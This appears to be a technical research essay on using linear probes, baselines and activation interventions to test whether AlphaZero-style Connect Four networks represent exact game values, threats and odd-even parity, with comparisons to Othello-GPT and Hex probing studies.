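The classifier is the better test of the exact value, and the regression shows whether the activations also carry information about distance. A regression can have a high r² because it predicts quick wins well, and still be unreliable in close positions. If a position has a solver score of +1 and the regression predicts −1, the squared error is only 4, but the predicted winner is wrong. If the score is +15 and the prediction is +10, the squared error is 25, although the predicted winner is right.

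Only about 2% of unfinished positions with 24 discs are drawn, so finding 1,000 draws by uniform sampling would mean labelling about 50,000 positions.

### What each baseline rules out

Each of these baselines tests one simple explanation for a probe's accuracy:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Number of discs alone | The probe relies on how common wins are at each stage |
| Raw board | A weighted sum of the discs is enough, for example one that favours the centre |
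| Untrained network | Randomly mixing the inputs is enough |
| The network's own v | The probe only recovers the estimate that the value head already gives |
| Random labels | The probe can fit almost anything |

The number of discs can't help within a single ply, because every position there has the same number. A classifier that knows nothing else averages 33% over the three classes. The number of discs can help the regression when plies are pooled, because the highest possible score falls from 17 with eight discs to 3 with 36.

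A probe on 256 activations has about three times as many weights as a probe on the raw board, which has only 84 inputs. McGrath and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where even an untrained network has far more activations than inputs. In Connect Four, an untrained network of the same design has as many activations as the trained one, so it is a fairer baseline than the raw board. Repeating the test with several sets of random weights would show how much this baseline varies.

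The control task described earlier would work for random labels. The number of training positions also matters, because a linear probe can usually fit any two-way labelling of up to about twice as many points as it has weights. This limit is about 500 positions for a probe on 256 activations and nearly 33,000 for one on the chess network's 16,384. With 100,000 training positions, a Connect Four probe couldn't simply memorise its labels.

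### When self-play results and exact values disagree

The value-head baseline is the hardest to interpret. v learns the average self-play result, which has the same sign as the exact value in most positions, so a probe could predict exact values well just by finding that average. Testing which of the two a probe has found requires positions where they disagree.

Suppose the player to move would lose against perfect play, but the opponent can win only by finding three difficult moves in a row. The search gives the right move half its visits each time, more than any other move. During training, the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, so the opponent plays all three correctly only (1/2)³ = 1/8 of the time. If the player to move wins all the other games, their average result is 7/8 − 1/8 = +0.75. A perfectly trained value head would output +0.75, although the exact value is −1.

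In this example, the agent prefers the right move every time and loses the win only because it chooses moves at random. The policy target contains information about the winning line that the value target doesn't, so the activations plausibly hold some of it. But if the search overlooks the winning move completely, neither target indicates that the position is lost, and the network could represent the exact value only by generalising from other positions. These two kinds of disagreement are worth reporting separately.

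Finding such positions takes more than one game from each candidate, because a player who usually loses from a lost position may win once if the opponent makes an unlikely blunder. A researcher could have the trained agent play 400 games from each candidate position, with the same randomness as in training. The standard error of the average result would then be at most 0.05.

Choosing positions by the average result, rather than choosing those where v is wrong, avoids an unfair comparison. On positions where v is wrong, the value head would score 0% by construction, and almost any other predictor would seem to contain information that the value head lacks.

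The probe also has to train on enough disagreements. If the two values agree in 95% of the training positions, a probe that follows the expected result is right 95% of the time and has little reason to use anything else. One solution is to use equal numbers of four kinds of position, leaving out draws for simplicity:

| | Player to move usually wins in self-play | Player to move usually loses in self-play |
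|---|---|---|
| **Exact win** | Agreement | Disagreement |
| **Exact loss** | Disagreement | Agreement |

Knowing which side usually wins in self-play now gives the right answer only half the time, but the size of the average can still help predict the answer. For example, if the averages are +0.95 and −0.95 where the two values agree, and +0.4 and −0.4 where they disagree, a rule that answers "win" only when v is above 0.7 would be right for three of the four groups, or 75% of positions. All four groups therefore need averages of similar size, as well as similar disc counts and distances to the end of the game.

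### Did the network hold the value, or did the probe compute it?

The figures below are invented to illustrate three possible results on such a balanced set, where guessing gives 50%.

| | Value head | Raw board | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 50% | 55% | 60% | 85% |
| Result B | 50% | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| Result C | 50% | 55% | 60% | 51% |

In result A, training has made the exact value much easier to read from the activations, although v doesn't show it. This would be evidence that the network represents the exact value but doesn't output it.

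In result B, the probe does almost as well when the network's weights are random. This means its accuracy comes mostly from information already in the board position, and the network's training added little or nothing. With 4,000 test positions, each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point lead could be due to chance.

Result C would suggest that the network has discarded information that the raw board contains, perhaps because predicting self-play results doesn't require it. Alternatively, the information might remain in a form that a linear probe can't read.

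A weaker interpretation of Result A is that the layer holds only features useful for working out the exact value, such as threats, and the probe has learned to combine them. Training the probe on fewer and fewer positions could help test this. If a single direction in the activations encodes the value, a few hundred examples may be enough, whereas a probe that has to combine many features should need more. It would also help to train the probe on early positions and test it on later ones, because a way of combining features that works early in the game may not work later.

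An intervention could then show whether the network uses the value. A researcher would shift the activations along the probe's direction, from "lost" towards "won", and see how v and the move probabilities change. If the policy head uses this information and the value head doesn't, the move probabilities should change while v stays about the same. McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so the researcher would also need to compare the results with shifts of the same size in random directions.

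The AVI networks would be a good reference because they have the same body as the AlphaZero networks but give more accurate values. If the probe finds exact values in neither, it may be too weak. If it finds exact values in the AVI networks but not in the AlphaZero networks, the training method is the likely reason, though the two methods also explore differently.

### Why memorising can't be the whole explanation

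A network could also appear to know exact values because it has stored many of them. How many it can store depends on its size. The body of Boige and colleagues' AlphaZero network has 16 layers of 256 units. Each layer has 256 × 256 weights and 256 constants, so the body has about 1.05 million parameters. The input layer and the two heads bring the total to roughly 1.2 million.

Connect Four has about 4.53 trillion positions, or nearly four million for each of the network's parameters. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes up less than 5 megabytes, so each bit would have to account for about 117,000 positions. Treating mirror images alike only halves this number. Even Böck's heavily compressed table is more than 18,000 times larger than the network.

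Training doesn't provide enough examples either. Even if all 150 million or so training positions were different, they would cover only about one position in 30,000, so a network that gave the exact value of every position would have to generalise.

This argument applies only to accuracy over the whole game. There are 184,275 positions after eight plies, so the network has more than six parameters for each and could in principle memorise all their values. High accuracy on the UCI dataset, which contains only such positions, would therefore be weak evidence of generalisation. Positions from the middle of the game are a better test, especially ones that never occurred in training. Neumann and Gros found that value error rises as positions become rarer, so comparing common and rare positions at the same ply would also be useful. A sharp drop in accuracy on the rare ones would suggest memorisation.

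No sample can show that a network is right everywhere. If a probe made no mistakes on 30,000 positions drawn uniformly from the whole game, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.01%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would be wrong on about 450 million positions.

### What compression would have to do

The rules of Connect Four and the negamax recursion fit on a page and determine the exact values of all 4.53 trillion positions. But following the recursion from an early position can mean examining billions of others. A network has a fixed number of steps, with about 1.2 million multiplications for each board it processes, so it would need a shortcut that is both small and fast to produce exact values.

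Garrido Merchán's hand-written network takes such a shortcut on the small board by combining general rules with a table of exceptions, but it covers fewer than two positions per parameter. A network with exact values for the standard board would have to cover about two million times as many positions per parameter. The comparison is rough because the hand-written network chooses moves and doesn't output values.

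Garrido Merchán concludes that the size of the table depends on a game's tactics rather than on its number of positions. He also had a network written for Othello on a 4 × 4 board, where a player has a choice of moves in only 45,387 positions. The Othello network needed more exceptions than the small Connect Four network, although that version of Connect Four has more than twice as many positions.

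A useful shortcut must ignore differences that don't affect the result and detect a single disc that does. In the position with three empty squares from the first section, a disc on a6 leads to a draw and one on g5 loses, although the two boards are otherwise identical. Averaging over similar-looking positions would obscure this difference. Counting odd and even threats is more promising, since it can determine the result of an ending from a few squares without a search.

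## Looking for threats and parity inside a trained network

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a Connect Four network represents odd and even threats. The available evidence comes from play. *Building Intelligent Agents for Connect-4* shows a position from a game between a self-taught agent and a program that plays perfectly from that position on. The perfect player is in zugzwang and will lose. The self-taught agent played well, but it could have done so without representing parity, for instance by favoring positions similar to ones that had led to wins in training.

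### What an agent for 4-in-a-row learned about threats

The closest study of threats inside a network is by Lin and colleagues, who trained AlphaZero agents on 4-in-a-row. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) introduced this game to study how people plan. Players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with four rows and nine columns. A player with three in a row can complete the line on the next turn unless the opponent blocks it. Unlike in Connect Four, the square underneath doesn't have to be filled first, so odd and even rows don't matter and zugzwang doesn't arise.

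Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to detect two features that human players use, three in a row and two in a row, from activations in the value head and an intermediate layer. The classifiers detected three in a row in both places but not two in a row. When Lin and colleagues added the missing features to the agent's policy and value outputs, its accuracy on their puzzles improved by 13%. In a later abstract, they reported a failure rate on puzzles of 93%, compared with 45% earlier, and an improvement of 15%. Because the reported results differ so much, the puzzles are weak evidence about AlphaZero in general.

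They also searched for patterns without defining any in advance. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the 256 activations at each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns and shows where on the board each pattern is active. Across 14,907 positions, it found patterns that followed horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines. In Connect Four, a pattern active at threats on rows 3 and 5 but not on row 4 would be a first hint of parity.

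Detecting three in a row is the easy part of analyzing threats in Connect Four. A network also has to determine which player will get the fourth square.

### Labels for every empty square

To train a probe for threats, a researcher needs labels that a program can compute from the board. Four are enough for a start:

- **Owner.** The program puts a first player's disc on the empty square and checks whether it completes a line, then does the same with a second player's disc. The square can be a threat for either player, for both or for neither.
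- **Parity.** The square's row is odd or even.
- **Playable.** The square is the lowest empty one in its column.
- **Dead.** The threat is directly above an opposing threat, or somewhere above a square that both players threaten. In the second case, whoever fills the shared square wins, so play never gets any higher.

The b column of Allis's game with ten winning squares shows why the last label matters:

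| Square | Threat for | Row | Playable | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 | Both | Even | No | Yes |
| b5 | First player | Odd | No | Yes |
| b4 | First player | Even | No | Yes |
| b3 | First player | Odd | No | Yes |
| b2 | Both | Even | No | No |
| b1 | Neither | Odd | Yes | – |

The f column has the same labels. A program that looked only at odd threats would count four for the first player, although the second player wins.

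Playable threats need to be treated separately because they are tactical. The player to move either wins on the square or has to block it. Allen doesn't count three stacked discs as a threat, since the fourth square is always playable.

The "dead" label has an exception when one threat is directly above an opposing one. Suppose the second player threatens e3 and the first player threatens e4. If the first player blocks at e3, they immediately threaten to win at e4, so the second player has to block there. If the disc on e3 also creates an immediate threat elsewhere, the second player can't stop both.

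### A rule for who runs out of safe moves

Control of zugzwang depends on the whole board, but a simple count gives a usable label. In each column, take the lowest threat that is neither dead nor playable, and call its row r. Both players avoid the square beneath it, so this square and everything above it, 8 − r squares in all, stay empty for the time being. With m discs on the board, the number of safe moves left is

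S = 42 − m − Σ(8 − r)

where the sum runs over the columns with such a threat. If S is even, the player to move runs out first. If it is odd, the opponent does.

Since the first player moves whenever m is even, the first player runs out exactly when S + m is even. Adding m to the formula cancels the number of discs, leaving a number that is even exactly when the rows r add up to an even number. This leads back to Allen's count of columns, where the second player runs out first if an odd number of columns have an odd threat, and the first player does otherwise. A network therefore doesn't need to track how full the board is to apply the rule. But the player who runs out doesn't always lose, because they may be able to give up a threat of their own, as in the four-case table.

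The rule is only approximate for several reasons:

- New threats can appear while the safe columns fill up, as in Allis's position with odd threats on c3 and f3.
- A player who can make a series of immediate threats can decide where the opponent moves.
- The lowest threat in a column doesn't always decide it. Two odd threats by different players normally favour the first player, whichever is lower.
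- Lines that still need two discs can be enough. According to Allen, three unfinished odd threats in separate columns may win for the first player.

Positions early in the game often have no threats to count, and for these the rule always predicts that the first player will run out of safe moves. A probe could score well on them by always giving that answer. It would be better to report the probe's accuracy separately for positions with zero, one and two odd threats, along with how often the rule's predicted result agrees with a solver's.

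### What the architecture makes easy

How a network could compute these labels depends on its layers. After k convolutions of size 3 × 3, the activations at a square can depend only on squares at most k rows and k columns away. The ends of the line a1-d1 are three columns apart, so the activations at d1 can't reflect a disc on a1 until the third convolution.

The network that Kong and colleagues trained has one convolution followed by residual blocks of two convolutions each, so the activations at d1 can't depend on a1 until the end of the first block. A probe that reads only the activations at d1 should miss the threat a1-d1 in any earlier layer, and if it detects the threat there, something is wrong with the experiment.

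*Model design*, a tutorial on Connect Four networks, points out that convolutions let a network learn a pattern once, such as three discs on a diagonal, and apply it everywhere on the board. But parity requires treating the same pattern differently on different rows. Since a convolution uses the same weights on every row, the network can only tell row 3 from row 4 by their distance from the edge of the board. Both rows are three steps from the nearest row outside the board, so this again takes three convolutions. It can take a fourth if the input has only two grids, because empty squares then have the same input values as the zeros that usually surround the board.

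In the fully connected network used by Boige and colleagues, each first-layer unit receives input from the whole board and has a separate weight for each square, so the network can easily distinguish odd rows from even ones. But it has to learn each line of four separately.

Because most of these agents receive the board from the mover's side, nothing in the input states who made the first move of the game, and parity is useless without this information. The network can get the answer from the disc counts:

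d = my discs − your discs

The difference d is the number of discs belonging to the player to move minus the number belonging to the opponent. It is always 0 when the first player is to move and −1 when the second player is. With 24 discs on the board, for example, each side has 12, so d = 0. With 15, the player to move has seven and the opponent eight, so d = −1. Like the total number of discs, d is a weighted sum of the inputs, so finding it in a later layer proves very little.

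Research on tic-tac-toe suggests that such easy information can dominate a network's activations. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to pick good moves and measured how clearly different properties separated the boards in a middle layer. After training, the stage of the game scored 2,330, whose turn it was scored 316, and the strategic situation, such as having to block, scored 194. The activations could also contain information that didn't affect the models' moves. Probes perfectly distinguished impossible boards from legal ones, but the models played ordinary moves on both.

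Combining d with a threat takes one more step. Let t be 1 if the player to move has an odd threat and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(t + d) is 1 only if that player has an odd threat and moved first. A single unit can compute this, so a network has enough capacity to use parity, but that doesn't show whether training leads it to do so.

### "Mine or yours" in an Othello network

How a researcher defines the labels can decide whether a linear probe succeeds. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello from a list of earlier moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to recover the board from the network's activations, labelling each square as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the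 player whose turn it is. With these labels, linear probes were over 99% accurate from the fourth layer on, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed which moves the network predicted.

A recent check supports the revised labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that knows where the players put their discs but not which discs were later flipped:

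| Labels | Baseline without flips | Probe on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8% | 74.5% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8% | 98.6% |

The black-and-white probe did no better than the baseline, so only the other probe's accuracy is evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

A Connect Four agent's input already marks each disc as "mine" or "yours", so recovering the discs from its activations would show nothing. How to label threats is still an open choice, however. A network might separately represent that the player to move has a threat on b5 and that this player moved second, without representing that the second player has an odd threat. A linear probe for the second player's odd threat could then fail, even though the network represents the information needed to infer it. Researchers should therefore try labelling threats relative to the player to move as well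 as by first and second player, and compare both with the probe baselines from the previous section.

### The same threat on two different rows

To test whether the network uses parity to evaluate positions, a researcher can start with two positions that are alike except that a threat is one row higher in one. In the position below, the second player (O) is to move.

```
6  O  .  O  X  O  X  .
5  X  .  X  O  X  O  .
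4  X  .  X  O  X  O  .
3  O  .  X  X  O  X  .
2  O  .  O  X  O  X  .
1  X  O  O  X  O  X  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g
```

The only threat on the board is the first player's at b4, which would complete the diagonal a5-d2. The only other lines either player could still create are vertical, and those are easy to block. If the second player plays b2, four empty squares remain in the b column and six in the g column. The second player can then answer every move by playing in the same column, which blocks b4 and draws the game.

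Swapping the discs on a5 and a6 moves the first player's threat up to b5, where a disc would complete the diagonal a6-d3. The number of discs, the heights of the columns and the side to move stay the same, but this time the first player can follow up. If the second player starts with the g column, play goes g1, g2, g3, g4, g5, g6, b2, b3, b4, and the first player wins on b5. Starting with b2 doesn't help, because the first player replies b3 and the second player still has to play b4 eventually.

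The exact value for the second player is therefore 0 with the threat on b4 and −1 with the threat on b5. In each version, both legal moves have the same value, so we have to look at v rather than the agent's choice of move.

A network that relies on short tactics should give the two positions about the same value. In both, neither player can win immediately or has anything to block, and neither of the second player's moves allows an immediate win.

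A simple preference for certain rows could still produce a difference between b4 and b5, so it helps to test more than two rows. The table shows what different networks would do in positions of this kind, with b2 the next free square and only the row of the threat varying:

| First player's threat | Exact result | Network with short tactics | Network that prefers low threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| b3 | First player wins | Avoids b2, but the value is about the same | Best for the first player |
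| b4 | Draw | No difference | In between |
| b5 | First player wins | No difference | Worst for the first player |

Only a network that distinguishes odd from even rows would rate b3 and b5 alike and b4 differently.

A network could also pass this test with a cruder rule, namely that an odd threat is always good for the first player. Adding a threat for the second player in another column separates this rule from a real understanding of control. The four-case table and Allen's rules predict the following results:

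| Second player's threat | First player's threat is odd | First player's threat is even | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First player wins | Draw | 1 |
| Even | First player wins | Second player wins | 2 |
| Odd | Draw | Draw | 0 |

If the network added a fixed bonus for an odd threat, the difference would normally be about the same in every row. The last row is the hardest to get right by accident, because the network's estimate has to stay about the same after a change that would decide the game if the second player had no odd threat. An estimate from the value head may also barely change if it is already close to +1 or −1, so the last row should count as a success only if both estimates are near 0.

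### Making the pairs and checking them

A program could produce such pairs by taking positions from games and swapping two neighbouring discs of different colours in the same column. This preserves the disc counts and column heights. The program would keep a pair if the swap moves one threat by one row and leaves all other threat labels unchanged. It should also check that both positions can arise in a legal game. Both positions in the example above can be reached by legal games that differ only in their last three moves.

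Swapping discs may also affect unfinished lines unrelated to the threat. As a control, one could make the same kind of swap where it doesn't move a threat and measure how much v changes. Another useful control is to move a threat by two rows, for example from row 3 to row 5, which shouldn't change the result.

Pons's solver would then check every pair, since the table can't rule out new threats or a series of forced moves. The solver's scores can also identify pairs in which the win is too far away for short tactics. In the example, the first player wins on the tenth ply.

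Pairs where the solver and the table disagree are worth keeping as a separate set. If v matches the table on these pairs, the network is probably using parity as a rule of thumb. If v matches the solver, the network must be using something else, such as a threat that will appear later. If v matches neither, the result is hard to interpret, because v also reflects mistakes in the training games.

### Moving a threat inside the network

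If v changes as predicted, the next step is to test whether the network's representation of the threat causes the change. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did a similar test on the chess network Leela. They ran it on a puzzle and on an altered version of that puzzle, copied some of the activations from the altered run into the original run, and measured the effect on the output.

For Connect Four, a researcher could first train linear probes for "the opponent has a threat on b4" and "the opponent has a threat on b5". The two sets of probe weights define two directions in the activations. Let h₄ and h₅ be the activations of one layer for the two versions of the position. The intervention replaces h₄ with

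h′ = h₄ + P(h₅ − h₄)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those two directions. The board in the input still has the threat on b4, but the altered layer now represents it on b5. If later layers use this information, v should fall from about 0 towards −1.

The size of the effect is easiest to judge as a share of the difference between the two original positions:

share = (v′ − v₄) / (v₅ − v₄)

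If v₄ = −0.1, v₅ = −0.9 and the intervention gives v′ = −0.7, the share is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. Replacing the whole layer would give 100% by definition if no connections bypass it, so that result wouldn't be informative. The important comparison is with random directions, as it is for the probe for exact values.

The same intervention can show whether the network goes on to calculate control of zugzwang. One would move the threat in an early layer and check whether this changes a later-layer probe's prediction of who runs out of safe moves. The strictest check would again use positions where the second player has an odd threat. The prediction should change, because the number of columns with odd threats changes from one to two, but v should stay close to 0. A network that merely treats odd threats as good for the first player would change v as well.

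A failed intervention would be harder to interpret. The network may represent threats in a way that two directions don't capture, or store the same information in several places. In a convolutional network, for instance, information about a threat may be in the activations for the squares holding the line's discs as well as those for the empty square. One could then copy the activations for all these squares and narrow down the set of squares afterwards.

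### When an agent might learn parity

Search may find winning threats before the network represents them. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, observed this in an AlphaZero agent for Hex on a 9 × 9 board. They tested the agent at 21 points during training for nine patterns that human players learn, such as two pieces that the opponent can't disconnect. For each pattern, they trained linear probes on 2,500 boards and built 100 boards on which the agent had to use the pattern to win or, for patterns that mark pointless moves, avoid those moves.

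The agent began to improve on these playing tests before the probes' accuracy improved, and it improved earlier with search than with the policy head alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search finds the patterns and the network then learns them by imitating the search.

Something similar could happen with parity. In the example with two open columns, there are at most 462 ways to fill the remaining squares, so a search with 512 simulations could find the result without help from the network. The games' results would then carry the position's value into the training data. Testing the matched pairs throughout training, with and without search, would show whether the search distinguishes b4 from b5 before v does. This should happen first in late endings and only later in positions with more open columns.

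The Hex results also suggest which layers to examine. Patterns that could win immediately were clearest to probes in the last layers, and patterns that would matter later were clearest in the middle layers. In Connect Four, playable threats may likewise be clearest near the output, and threats that depend on zugzwang in the middle layers.

Lovering and colleagues did not test whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board causes the agent to misplay it. Their agent never fully learned to avoid dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. At the end of training, it still played such moves in 25% of the tests, perhaps because they do no harm once the game is decided. Training may likewise put little pressure on a Connect Four network to track dead threats when one side is winning anyway. A fair test of whether the network recognises dead threats would use positions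 in which treating one as live gives the wrong result.
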